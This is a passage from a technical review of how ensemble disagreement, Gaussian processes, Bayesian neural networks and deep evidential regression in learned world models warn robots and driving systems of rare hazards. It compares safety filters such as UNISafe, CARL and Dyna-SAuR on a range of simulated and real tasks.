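| Step | Real robot | Imagined robot | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | On familiar floor | On familiar floor | 0.02 |
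| 6 | At the ledge | At the ledge | 0.30 |
| 7 | Falling | Almost back on familiar floor | 0.05 |
| 8 to 15 | Lying below the ledge | On familiar floor | 0.02 |

The rollout ends safely, and the members' predictions all agree for its last eight steps. An alarm with a threshold of 0.10 would sound at step 6 if it checked disagreement at every step, but not if it checked the average over the rollout, which is 0.04. If the encoder represents the ledge as an ordinary floor marking, disagreement at step 6 would also be 0.02, and neither alarm would sound.

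This is an inference, because Berger and colleagues measured body positions and rewards, not crashes. Other studies test parts of it.

A driving world model can replace a crash with a safe future. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) gave two video models, Vista and GEM, images from 100 dashcam recordings that ended in a collision. Even with images from half a second before impact, Vista generated a collision in only 9 per cent of the scenes and GEM in only 12 per cent. In the other scenes, the car stopped or left its prescribed path, the gap between the vehicles stopped closing, or the other road user swerved or vanished. Such models are trained almost entirely on drives that ended safely.

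A new model trained on accident videos as well as routine driving generated the collision in 86 per cent of the scenes. It also generated false collisions in 8 per cent of similar-looking safe clips, compared with 2 per cent for Vista and GEM. The new model's training loss also gave more weight to other road users, so the accident videos may not account for the whole improvement. The study did not use ensembles, so it does not show whether several copies of Vista would have disagreed about the missing crashes.

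In *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026) measured disagreement in a driving simulator. They also trained a small classifier to detect obstacles from an RSSM's latent state. Its AUC was 0.85 with the real image available and 0.71 after 15 imagined steps, so the rollout had lost some of the information about the obstacle. When disagreement among five prediction heads was used to tell scenes with obstacles from scenes without them, its AUC was close to chance, at 0.52 after one step and 0.51 after 15.

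This fits the inference, but it comes from one trained model tested on 200 sequences. The classifier was trained on states that included real images, so some of its decline may come from applying it to a different kind of state. Disagreement was also tested as a sign that an obstacle was present, not that the model had lost track of it. The car hit every obstacle when Kwon and colleagues withheld the true obstacle positions, but they had also removed the built-in evasive manoeuvres, so the collisions do not show how much harm the lost information caused.

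### Checks against real observations

A new camera image can correct the model's predictions. In *Biased Dreams*, the error from unfamiliar starting states fell when the RSSM received an image at every step. A robot that replans after each image therefore discards a plan based on an imagined recovery before completing it, but replanning cannot undo an action that took the robot over the ledge.

Arriving images do not always reveal that a place is new, either. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, trained four world models in a maze and then opened a door to a room that had been sealed. They measured how well different signals told images of the new room from familiar ones:

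| World model | AUC, latent ensemble | AUC, one-step prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| EMERALD | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| OC-STORM | 0.59 | 0.16 |

An AUC below 0.5 means the signal was usually lower in the new room. The room had the same kind of walls as the rest of the maze, so its images were easy to predict. A low prediction error there is reasonable, but it shows that visual surprise is a poor test of whether the robot has been somewhere before. Wen and colleagues ran these comparisons to support their own method, which scored between 0.77 and 0.96.

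Part of that method keeps earlier warnings from being lost. It gives each imagined step a trust value between 0 and 1 and multiplies the values along the rollout. After a step with a trust of 0.7, the product cannot rise above 0.7, even if the rollout returns to familiar floor. The method does not use an ensemble, but a designer could combine an ensemble's scores in the same way. Infoprop's limit on total uncertainty also preserves earlier warnings.

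Other checks examine the prediction before the real image arrives. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., 2026) trained a network on real transitions to judge whether a predicted state could follow from the current one. The network detected false predictions in two simulated navigation tasks with an AUC of up to 0.80. Such a check could catch a prediction that the robot jumps from the ledge to the middle of the floor. It would probably miss a prediction that the robot stops just short of the edge, because a different action could have led to that state.

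Hansen and Wang are more optimistic. They found three signals that each had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with rollout error on 9,000 test sequences from 200 simulated tasks. One signal decodes a predicted latent state into an image, encodes that image again and measures how much the state has changed. On ten unfamiliar tasks, this signal was almost four times as high before further training on 50 human-controlled trajectories from each task as it was afterward. This is good evidence that a single model can be used to find gaps in its training data without an ensemble. A crash is harder to detect this way if the model predicts an ordinary scene in its place, since that scene should change little when decoded and encoded again.

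### Shorter rollouts

Short rollouts limit accumulated error in latent models, as they do in MBPO. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026), a study of simulated driving, found that latent predictions stayed consistent with the environment over short horizons and drifted over longer ones. Rollouts of moderate length gave the best policies. Disagreement is also most useful at the start of a rollout, before an imagined recovery can hide the hazard.

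But some of the loss happens immediately. In the simulator study by Kwon and colleagues, almost half of the obstacle signal's decline over 15 steps occurred in the first step. Vista and GEM also missed most collisions that were only half a second away.

A short rollout may also end before it reaches the hazard. A robot that travels at 2 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 seconds and 2 metres to stop. If each step of its model covers 0.1 seconds, a five-step rollout covers only the next metre. By the time a ledge appears in the rollout, the robot is too close to stop.

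## Tests of disagreement as a safety alarm

Disagreement can prevent harm only if the robot's software acts on it. An alarm needs a score for each state and action, a threshold above which it sounds, and a fallback action to replace the planned one. For the delivery robot, the score could be its ensemble's disagreement and the fallback could be braking.

Designers usually set the alarm threshold on held-out data, for example at the level of disagreement that 95 per cent of recorded transitions stay below. Because such data contain few or no hazards, designers can use them to estimate how often the alarm will sound in ordinary operation, but not how many hazards it will catch.

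### Why most alarms are false

Because hazardous transitions are rare, most alarms are false, as in the detection of large model errors. Suppose one transition in 1,000 is hazardous, and an alarm detects 90 per cent of hazardous transitions but also sounds on 5 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 transitions, it detects 90 of the 100 hazards and sounds falsely 4,995 times, so only 1.8 per cent of its alarms are correct.

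Catching the last 10 hazards would raise the share of alarms that are correct to only 2.0 per cent. Reducing false alarms would help much more, but the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to 0.09 per cent for half the alarms to be correct.

An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on. If each hazard causes a loss of 10,000 units and the fallback always prevents it, using the fallback avoids an average loss of about 177 units per alarm. Braking a delivery robot for a second loses far less than that, but abandoning the delivery might lose more. A person who had to check every alarm would see about 55 false ones for each correct one and might stop checking carefully.

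The arithmetic also assumes that hazardous transitions tend to have higher scores than harmless ones. This could be true at the ledge, but in the grip example every lift has the same score, so the designer is deciding whether the robot should use the grip at all.

### Early evidence from games

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, trained agents on a limited number of game levels and counted catastrophes on new ones. The simpler game was a five-by-five gridworld with one goal cell and one lava cell, and stepping onto the lava was the catastrophe. After training on 1,000 layouts, a single agent still walked into lava on new ones.

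Averaging the estimates of nine separately trained networks significantly reduced these catastrophes. So did a blocking classifier, trained on recorded actions labelled by whether a catastrophe had followed. If the classifier gave the chosen action too high a probability of catastrophe, the agent tried its next-best action. With more than 100 training layouts, the classifier also lowered the number of layouts the agent solved, possibly because it raised too many false alarms.

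In CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent jumps over lava to reach a coin, combining five agents did not significantly reduce catastrophes. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the results differ from those in the gridworld because of timing. The catastrophe in the gridworld comes one step after the bad action, whereas in CoinRun the agent lands in the lava several steps after it jumps and cannot change course in mid-air.

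They then tested whether the CoinRun ensemble could at least call for help. Their alarm score was

U = αμ + βσ

where μ is the average of the five agents' estimates of future reward and σ is the standard deviation of those estimates. For agents trained on only 10 levels, including σ made it easier to predict a catastrophe on the next step. It helped less for catastrophes within ten steps, and less after training on more levels. The signal was therefore most useful when the agent was probably already in the air.

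These results support dynamics ensembles only by analogy, because none of the ensembles contained dynamics models. The gridworld networks estimated the future reward of each action, and the CoinRun networks estimated it from each state. Unlike disagreement about the next state, disagreement about reward takes some account of harm, because falling into lava changes the reward and a harmless detail of the scenery does not.

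### How UNISafe treats unfamiliar states as failures

UNISafe, which Seo and colleagues built after seeing a car jump out of a forbidden region in an imagined rollout, uses a dynamics ensemble. It starts with a Dreamer-style world model trained on a fixed log, with every step labeled as failure or no failure. A classifier, ℓ(z), learns to output a negative number for latent states that show a failure.

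Seo and colleagues then freeze the world model and train five or ten separate networks to predict its next latent state, each with a Gaussian. Their disagreement score, u, has the same form as the expected information gain described earlier, but uses a type of entropy with an exact formula for mixtures of Gaussians. For two members with equal variance σ² in one dimension, and means a distance Δ apart, the score is

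u = −log[ (1 + e^(−Δ²/4σ²)) / 2 ]

The same gap between the members' means gives a smaller u when the members predict more noise. If the means are 0.2 apart, u is 0.38 when σ is 0.1 but 0.005 when σ is 1.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold, ε, using held-out trajectories, of which there were 100 in one task. For each trajectory, they found the level of disagreement that 95 per cent of its steps stayed below, and they took the 96th smallest of these 100 levels as ε. This is a form of conformal prediction, and it guarantees that a new trajectory from the same source has at least a 95 per cent chance of exceeding ε on no more than 5 per cent of its steps. The guarantee therefore permits the false alarm rate in the arithmetic above. It does not guarantee that any particular share of hazards will exceed ε, and it no longer strictly applies once the alarm changes the robot's behaviour, because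 the new trajectories then come from a different source.

UNISafe combines the known failures with the unfamiliar states in a single safety margin:

margin = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant. The margin is negative if the state shows a failure or if the disagreement is above the threshold. A method called reachability analysis then works out which states lead unavoidably to a negative margin. Leaving out a discount factor that helps training, it looks for a value function V that satisfies

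V(now) = min{ margin now, highest V(next) over all actions }

V is the lowest margin the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as it can. If V is negative, no sequence of actions avoids both failure and unfamiliar states. Reinforcement learning inside the world model approximates V and trains a fallback policy to keep V high.

This gives the robot time to react. If a delivery robot needs 2 metres to stop, V would ideally turn negative about 2 metres before the ledge, even if disagreement rises only at the edge. V keeps the lowest margin along the imagined path, so an earlier warning remains even if the predictions then return to familiar states through the attraction described in the previous section. But if the ensemble members agree at the ledge and the classifier does not detect the fall, V stays positive even as the robot goes over.

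The filter allows the planned action if V at the predicted next state is above a small positive limit. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over. If the ensemble's disagreement about the fallback action is above ε, the robot halts and waits for a person.

### What UNISafe prevented

Seo and colleagues first used a simulated car that drives at constant speed and can only steer, for which they could calculate which states were truly unsafe. The training log held 1,000 safe trajectories that never entered the forbidden area. UNISafe recognised 95 per cent of unsafe states and 93 per cent of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states it recognised to 43 per cent, so even a good score needs a well-chosen threshold.

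In a second task, the car had to avoid an obstacle in the middle of an arena, and the log contained 1,000 expert trajectories and 50 random ones that could include collisions. A filter that used only labelled failures classed 30 per cent of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5 per cent for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starting positions, the car stayed safe in 82 per cent of runs with UNISafe and 63 per cent with the other filter, but over all starting positions the two did about equally well. The surroundings outside the arena were unfamiliar but harmless. Disagreement alone could not have exempted them, and Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to switch off the disagreement penalty there.

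The larger simulation involved a robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. Seo and colleagues ran each filter from 1,000 starting conditions:

| What the filter counted as failure | Failed | Unfinished | Succeeded | Filter active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 41% | 1% | 58% | 0% |
| Labelled failures | 30% | 1% | 68% | 7% |
| Unfamiliar states, after training only on successes | 28% | 1% | 71% | 14% |
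| Both, with the UNISafe score | 20% | 8% | 72% | 38% |
| Both, with the spread of predicted means | 18% | 28% | 54% | 51% |
| Both, with the largest predicted variance | 25% | 11% | 64% | 39% |

Combining labels with disagreement worked better than using either alone, which is the best evidence here that disagreement can improve a failure classifier. UNISafe halved the failures compared with no filter, but one attempt in five still failed.

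The ordinary spread of the means did no worse at preventing failures, since chance could explain the difference of two percentage points. However, more than a quarter of attempts using it never finished. Seo and colleagues attribute this to the spread mixing noise with model uncertainty. The scaling in their own score probably also explains part of the result, because it gives less weight to differences between members' predictions where the predicted noise is large.

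Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a real robot arm that pulled a block from a Jenga tower and placed it on top. The log held 720 recordings, 90 of them collapses. They replayed 50 action sequences that had each brought the tower down, and fewer of them did so with UNISafe than with the filter that used only labelled failures. Because every sequence had originally ended in a collapse, the replay measured hazards caught but not false alarms. Some evidence on false alarms comes from a human operator, who could still tilt the blocks and pull them out while UNISafe was running.

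### A slippery zone that disagreement missed

*When World Models Lie* tested UNISafe on a hazard that looks familiar. The world model learned from 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car. The researchers then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as before. The car's position, heading and steering were all still familiar, and only the motion they produced had changed.

UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle. A map of the score showed no noticeable difference between inside and outside the zone. The ensemble members had all learned the old dynamics, so their predictions agreed on the wrong speed.

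The study's own method relies on observed error. At each step, it compares the latent state the model predicted, ẑ, with the state z that the encoder infers from the new camera image:

e = ‖z − ẑ‖

The filter uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, then evaluates the planned action by the least safe state within that radius. The filter becomes more cautious as the errors grow, with almost no change when they are small.

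Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the radius as the robot moves. The radius is the (1 − α_t) quantile of the recorded errors, up to a fixed maximum, and after each step

α_(t+1) = α_t + λ(α − miss)

where miss is 1 if the last error fell outside the radius and 0 otherwise. With the study's settings of α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers α_t by 0.04, which widens the radius, and a hit raises it by 0.01. Without the fixed maximum, the rule therefore settles at about one miss in every five steps.

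When the car entered the slippery zone, the observed error rose sharply, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time. This worked because the extra speed caused a measurable but harmless error before it could cause a collision. A slip of the grip would produce no smaller error beforehand.

The method's formal guarantee is fairly loose. It covers the maximum radius too, and with the settings for the study's simulated robot arm it states that, with 95 per cent probability, the share of steps with an error outside the radius is at most

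0.2 + 0.1 + 17/T

over a trajectory of T steps. That is 47 per cent for 100 steps and 32 per cent for 1,000. The guarantee limits surprising predictions, not accidents, and it requires new trajectories to resemble the calibration data, which the filter's own interventions can prevent.

### What each kind of caution costs

The robot arm in *When World Models Lie* had to move a globe to a shelf without toppling a vase. Under ordinary conditions, the error-based filter had the fewest failures. When the researchers changed the time step between the model's predictions, or delayed the camera images by up to four steps, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled. The error-based filter completed the task most often under these changes, and failed far less than the other two filters, one of which used no uncertainty signal.

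More attempts also went unfinished than before the changes. The fallback policy could pull the arm back from the vase, but the task policy had never learned to resume from there. The study argues that an unfinished attempt is better than a broken vase because the robot can try again. That is reasonable for a tabletop robot, but less so for a car on a motorway, where stopping can itself cause a crash.

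Further tests used a real arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed 20 successful and 20 failed throws in each of three conditions with four filters, for 480 runs in total. When they jerked the dustpan, both UNISafe and the error-based filter rescued many of the throws that would have missed, since the unusual action raised the ensemble's disagreement. When they delayed the images by ten steps, UNISafe's score remained low in the example they examined, because each old image still looked familiar. The best of the other filters made half as many rescues as the error-based filter. Because the runs replayed fixed actions, UNISafe had no opportunity to stall.

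The error-based filter has to search for the least safe state at every step, which raised its computing time from about 17 to 40 milliseconds, still within the 67 milliseconds available. Its more serious drawback is that it can respond only after an error occurs. UNISafe can refuse an action that the robot has never tried, but in doing so it also refuses many harmless ones.

### Caution without an alarm

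An ensemble can also make a planner cautious without a separate alarm. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) presents CARL, which first trains a PETS ensemble in many practice environments where failure does no damage, such as simulated cars of different widths. CARL then keeps learning in a new environment, for example with a wider car, where it must avoid catastrophes.

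One version of CARL scores each plan by the worst half of its particles instead of all of them. The other uses practice data with labelled catastrophes. Each member learns to predict the probability of a catastrophe, and the planner subtracts a penalty proportional to

g = Σ_t (share of members whose predicted probability at step t exceeds β)

The share of ensemble members that predict a crash measures predicted harm, which is different from disagreement. If one member in five predicts a crash, the share is 0.2 and the variance of the yes-or-no predictions is 0.16. If all five do, the share is 1 and the variance is 0, so a penalty on disagreement would be zero even though every member predicted a crash.

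Zhang and colleagues counted catastrophes over ten episodes of adaptation in most tasks:

- With the widest car, twice as wide as any in training, every other method touched the edge of the road in nearly every episode. The version with labelled catastrophes did so much less often, and was the only method to complete the turn.
- With the longest pole on cartpole, about three times the greatest training length, every method including CARL failed in nearly every episode. Caution only delayed the failure.
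- In a simulated hand that rotated two balls, the version with labels dropped them less often than ordinary planning at all six ball sizes. The version that used the worst half of the particles performed worst overall.

General pessimism was therefore less reliable than predicting the specific harm. CARL could predict that harm because its training had included many catastrophes.

Dyna-SAuR, the method in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, uses a signal closer to ensemble disagreement. It trains a seven-member ensemble and uses Infoprop's entropy to define a region where the model is reliable. It counts leaving that region as a failure, just like a fall, and trains a filter in the model to block actions that lead to either. The robot then collects data with the filter active and retrains the ensemble, which enlarges the reliable region and allows the filter to accept more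 actions.

Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure in each of ten training runs on a version of cartpole in which the cart had to approach the end of its track. On this task and on a simulated walker, it had at least a hundred times fewer failures than the comparison methods. Every state and action tested inside the trust region on cartpole had a one-step error below 0.01, so low disagreement was a good sign of an accurate prediction on this smooth task.

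Those counts leave out the initial data, which the researchers collected without safety constraints over 30,000 steps for cartpole and 4 million for the walker. The safe learning methods used for comparison had the same number of uncounted steps, so the comparison is fair in this respect, but the total number of failures was higher than the count. A robot that must not fall would need initial data from another source. Infoprop without a filter also earned more reward on both tasks, as expected of an agent free to take risks.

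### Waiting for a surprise

Monitors based on prediction error don't need an ensemble. In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) kept a single DreamerV3 world model running after training. At every step, it predicted the next 16 observations. Once those steps had passed, the monitor calculated the average absolute difference between the predicted and actual observations.

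The error rose when researchers increased gravity by half for a simulated walker, tripled the gear ratio of a robot arm's elbow, or struck a real 600-gram quadcopter with a broomstick. The error returned to normal once the quadcopter regained its balance. The model had no examples of any of these events. The main strength of such a monitor is that it can detect a fault nobody anticipated, even when the input looks entirely familiar.

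Setting a threshold is harder than it looks from these examples. The arm's smoothed error was about 0.4 while the arm held a ball in place and about 1.0 after the elbow fault. But it had already reached about 1.5 while the arm was picking up the ball normally. A fixed threshold low enough to catch the fault would also have set off the alarm during ordinary work. Domberg and Schildbach also monitored errors in predicted reward, which rose clearly after the fault.

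The delay matters too. If each step takes 0.1 seconds, the full average is available 1.6 seconds after the prediction, by which time a robot moving at 2 metres per second has travelled 3.2 metres. A one-step error, as in *When World Models Lie*, is available sooner but still after the event.

### Learning from labelled failures

A classifier trained on labelled failures can warn before a failure happens and, unlike disagreement, predicts harm directly. It is limited by which failures were logged and by how long before each failure its labels begin. Kenton and colleagues note that their blocking classifier could stop only the last action before a catastrophe, not an earlier one that had already made it unavoidable. UNISafe's reachability analysis and CARL's sum over future steps both give earlier warning.

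For a rare outcome, the threshold should depend on how much the robot stands to gain and lose. Suppose the log contains one jump in 1,000 lifts and a classifier learns the correct frequency, 0.001. With the gridworld example's threshold of 0.5, it would never block the risky grip. But if that grip earns only 4 more than the safe one and a jump carries a penalty of 10,000, the robot should refuse the grip whenever the probability of a jump exceeds 0.0004. With that threshold, the same classifier would correctly block the grip, though it would still give no warning if the log contained no jump.

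UNISafe's ensemble would add little in either case, because its members would barely disagree about the grip. Even if one member had trained on the jump and another had not, their predicted variances of 0.11 and 0.01 would give a disagreement score of only about 0.04. The maximum score, for two members that disagree completely, is 0.69.

### Which hazards the tests covered

Most of the studies tested hazards that followed reliably from an unfamiliar state or action:

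| Study | Hazard tested | Random, rare outcome at a familiar input? |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Never-visited inputs: known dangers in new layouts | No |
| Seo and colleagues | Never-visited inputs; in the second car task, also a hazard seen at most a few times | No |
| *When World Models Lie* | Common inputs where the hazard had not yet occurred (slippery zone); unfamiliar actions (jerked dustpan) | No, the car sped up every time |
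| Zhang and colleagues | Never-visited conditions, after many catastrophes in practice | No |
| *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* | Never-visited inputs | No |
| Domberg and Schildbach | Common inputs with changed dynamics or a sudden push | Only as single staged events, detected afterwards |

Part of CARL's driving test also involved familiar inputs with a new outcome, because a wide car can touch the edge of the road from a position that was safe for every car in training. RAZER's wind experiment, described earlier, had random outcomes at familiar inputs, but the wind was frequent.

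None of these tests measured whether disagreement can warn of an action that fails at random once in 1,000 tries. Such a test would need far more runs than any of them used. A tester would need about 47,000 episodes with the alarm and as many without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the alarm had cut failures from one episode in 1,000 to one in 2,000.

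## How Bayesian and evidential methods compare

Ensembles roughly approximate Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of possible models and uses the data to work out how plausible each one is. If ensembles miss rare hazards only because the approximation is rough, a more exact method should catch those hazards. Evidential methods save effort by training a single network to output its own uncertainty. Bayesian and evidential methods both face the same three cases as ensembles: an unvisited place, a hazard that has not yet occurred, and a hazard that has occurred a few times.

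### Exact inference with Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process, the statistical model that did best on the road speeds, performs Bayesian inference exactly. Its designer chooses a noise variance σ² and a kernel k(x, x′), which determines how similar the outcomes at two inputs should be. For a log with outcomes y, the predicted mean and the epistemic variance at a new input x are

mean = k_xᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

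variance = k(x, x) − k_xᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k_x

Here K contains the kernel values between all pairs of recorded inputs, k_x contains those between x and each recorded input, and I is the identity matrix. The variance is k(x, x) before any data and falls when the log contains inputs similar to x.

The outcomes y appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance. With a fixed kernel and noise level, the epistemic uncertainty therefore depends on where the robot collected data, not on what happened there. For the grip, the variance reduces to the linear-Gaussian formula given earlier for random functions, so the standard deviation after 1,000 tries is about 0.003 whether none or a hundred of them ended in a jump.

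In practice, engineers usually fit the noise level to the log, so the predicted uncertainty does depend on the outcomes. But Gaussian process dynamics models typically assume the same noise everywhere, as Huang, Cui and colleagues point out in *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Suppose the 1,000 lifts belong to a log of 100,000 transitions with the same ordinary scatter. One jump then raises the shared noise variance from 0.01 to 0.011, and the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.105. An ensemble that learns a separate noise level for each input would at least predict a standard deviation of 0.33 for the grip.

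Treating the noise level as unknown doesn't solve the problem either. The exact predictive distribution is then a Student's t-distribution with about as many degrees of freedom as there are records. After 1,000 clean tries, its tails are so thin that the probability of a movement beyond 5 units is below 10^-250.

These models miss the jump because they all represent outcomes as scattered around a single mean. If the designer instead assumes that the part jumps with some unknown probability r, Bayesian inference about r gives the count from earlier, with an estimate of 1/1,002 after 1,000 tries without a jump. The count and the Gaussian process are both exact Bayesian methods, and they differ only in which outcomes they allow. The hazards a model can warn about therefore depend on the outcomes it allows as well as on its inference method.

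For places the robot has never visited, the kernel matters most. A common choice is τ² exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where τ² is the variance before any data, d is the distance between two inputs, and the length scale ℓ determines how quickly similarity fades with distance. If only the nearest well-measured record on each side of the 30-centimetre floor hatch is counted, the standard deviation in the middle of the hatch is 1.6 per cent of τ with a length scale of 1 metre, and 89 per cent with a length scale of 10 centimetres. The shorter length scale would give a clear warning at the hatch, but also at any harmless spot 15 centimetres from the nearest record.

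Exact Gaussian processes require a lot of computation. Caron and colleagues note that training time grows with the cube of the number of records in the log, and that each component of the state needs its own process. Sparse versions reduce this computation by summarising the log with a small set of representative points. Deep kernels first compress the inputs with a neural network, but they then assign the same uncertainty to any two situations with the same compressed features, as ensembles with shared layers do.

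### Bayesian neural networks and their shortcuts

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights w instead of one fixed setting. Bayes' rule gives

p(w | data) ∝ p(data | w) p(w)

and the prediction is an average over this distribution. Nobody can calculate the average exactly for a network with thousands or millions of weights, so researchers approximate it in several ways.

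Monte Carlo dropout is one of the least computationally demanding methods. Dropout randomly switches off units in a network during training. Monte Carlo dropout also does this during prediction, running the network several times on the same input and measuring how much the outputs vary. Huang and colleagues warn that this variation depends heavily on the dropout rate and the size of the network.

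Suppose one unit predicts that the robot will advance 1 metre, and dropout leaves the unit on with probability 0.9. A model trained with squared error outputs 1 metre when the unit is on and zero when it is off, so the standard deviation of its predictions is 0.3 metres. If 100 units share the prediction equally, the standard deviation falls to about 0.03 metres. Neither figure depends on the number of records in the log, but epistemic uncertainty should.

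A Bayesian last layer treats most of the network as fixed and applies exact inference only to the final layer. Moberg, Svensson and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Linear Regression on Deep Representations*, first train an ordinary network that predicts a mean and a noise variance σ²(x). They then take the features z(x) from its last hidden layer and fit a Bayesian linear regression to them. The total predicted variance is

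σ²(x) + z(x)ᵀ V z(x)

V = [ I/g + Σ_n z_n z_nᵀ / σ_n² ]⁻¹

where g is the prior variance of each weight in the final layer. As with the Gaussian process, the outcomes do not appear in the epistemic term, zᵀVz. They affect it only through the features and the noise that the network has learned. If one jump raises the learned noise variance of the grip from 0.01 to 0.11, the epistemic standard deviation rises from about 0.003 to 0.010, exactly as it did when ensemble members resampled the log.

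Like ensembles, particle methods train several networks together, but they add a repulsive term that pushes the networks apart. This counters ensemble collapse where the data allow different predictions, but 1,000 clean lifts leave almost no room for different predictions at the grip.

### Direct comparisons in control tasks

Researchers have replaced the ensemble in PETS with several of these methods. Moberg and colleagues compared a single ordinary network, an ensemble of five, a network with a Bayesian last layer, and an ensemble of five networks with Bayesian last layers, running each ten times. On CartPole, the single ordinary network did poorly, the network with a Bayesian last layer matched or slightly beat the ordinary ensemble, and the ensemble with Bayesian last layers clearly did best. On Reacher, in which a simulated arm with seven joints reaches for a target, all four performed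 about equally well.

Moberg and colleagues concluded that accurate uncertainty doesn't help PETS on Reacher, so a method with better uncertainty estimates would not score better on that task. They also evaluated the uncertainty estimates more directly, by the likelihood of held-out data on ten standard regression datasets. The single network with a Bayesian last layer was competitive with an ordinary ensemble, and the ensemble of such networks was best or roughly tied for best on nine of the ten. None of these datasets tests detection of rare hazards.

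Kaur (2025), in *Entropy-Regularized Gradient Estimators for Approximate Bayesian Inference*, tested five particle methods in PETS. The average rewards per episode were:

| Task | Ordinary ensemble | Five particle methods, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 195.7 | 196.0 to 197.3 |
| Pusher | −69.0 | −62.1 to −45.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,394 | 3,600 to 6,185 |

All five particle methods did better than the ensemble on Pusher, in which an arm pushes an object to a target. On HalfCheetah only one did better, and the difference was smaller than the ensemble's error margin of 1,441. The results for these two tasks are averages of only two runs.

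Kaur evaluated uncertainty only in image classification, using the ratio of uncertainty on unfamiliar images to uncertainty on familiar ones. For networks trained on pictures of clothing, the ratio was 4.4 for the ordinary ensemble and between 5.7 and 6.0 for four of the five particle methods. For CIFAR-10, none of the particle methods noticeably improved the ratio. Whether they improve the uncertainty of a dynamics model remains untested.

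Caron and colleagues compared Gaussian processes, deep kernels and ensembles as models for exploration. An agent had to find a large reward at the far end of a chain of 50 states. The Gaussian process and the deep kernel did only marginally better than the ensemble, and Caron and colleagues consider the ensemble reliable enough for this purpose.

The choice of bonus calculated from the model seemed to matter more. In another of their experiments, the agent had to drive an underpowered car up a hill, with more noise in some states than in others. Using the same ensemble, it succeeded within 1,000 steps in 8 of 20 runs with a bonus for total predictive uncertainty, and in 18 of 20 with a bonus for expected information gain.

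Discarding evidence about a hazard can even raise reward. Huang and colleagues developed DPETS, which combines an ensemble with a restricted form of dropout. Unlike PETS, it passes only the predicted means from one step of a rollout to the next, which keeps noise from building up. This raised the best average return from 1,201 to 3,428 on Hopper and from 2,323 to 4,151 on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, but made almost no difference on Pusher. After one jump, however, the predicted variance contains nearly everything an ensemble has learned about the danger of the grip, and DPETS leaves this out of later steps. Its success on tasks without rare hazards is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle the grip.

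The same study included Deep PILCO, an older method that relies on Monte Carlo dropout alone. It failed on every benchmark except the simplest, an inverted pendulum, while PETS also did fairly well on Pusher. The methods differ in how they plan as well as in how they estimate uncertainty, so dropout may not be the only reason Deep PILCO did worse.

The road-speed experiment described earlier is better evidence that Bayesian methods can improve the uncertainty estimates themselves, because the Bayesian graph network had a better likelihood score than the ensemble and nearly the same average error. But the experiment included no sudden hazards.

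### How deep evidential regression works

Deep evidential regression, which Amini and colleagues introduced in 2020, needs only one network and one pass through it. An ordinary probabilistic network outputs one Gaussian for the next state. An evidential network outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, which describe a distribution over possible Gaussians:

- The predicted mean is γ.
- The aleatoric variance, the average noise variance of the possible Gaussians, is β/(α − 1).
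- The epistemic variance, the variance of their means, is β/(ν(α − 1)).

If Bayes' rule produced these numbers, ν would count the measurements behind the estimate of the mean, and the epistemic variance would shrink as the robot collected data. But no such rule connects ν to the log. The network has to learn it by minimising a loss, which for an observed outcome y is

−log p(y) + λ |y − γ| (2ν + α)

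The first term rewards the network for giving the outcome a high probability. The second is a penalty, weighted by λ, that reduces ν and α, the network's supposed evidence, wherever its predictions are wrong.

Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, showed that this loss cannot determine how to split the variance. Averaging over all the possible Gaussians gives a t-distribution with 2α degrees of freedom, a centre of γ and a squared width of

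β(1 + ν) / (αν)

The log contains only outcomes, so it can only tell the network about this averaged distribution. Many combinations of ν and β produce the same one. With α = 2, for example:

| ν | β | Squared width | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.818 | 1 | 1.82 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.182 | 1 | 0.18 | 1.82 |

All three rows assign identical probabilities to every possible outcome, so no amount of data can favour one over another. Yet an engineer would draw opposite conclusions from the top and bottom rows, because they resemble the wet floor and the ramp respectively.

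The penalty does not usefully resolve the ambiguity, because for the same predicted distribution, a smaller ν gives a smaller penalty whatever the data. Perfect training would therefore push ν towards zero, and the model would classify almost all the variance as epistemic, even on a floor the robot had crossed a million times.

### What the evidential score responds to

In practice, training stops before networks reach that extreme, and their scores often look sensible. Meinert and colleagues trained 50 networks on 1,000 points from a cubic curve between −4 and 4, with noise of standard deviation 3. Epistemic uncertainty was correctly high outside the range of the data, but the aleatoric estimate peaked at about 0.7, well below the true value of 3.

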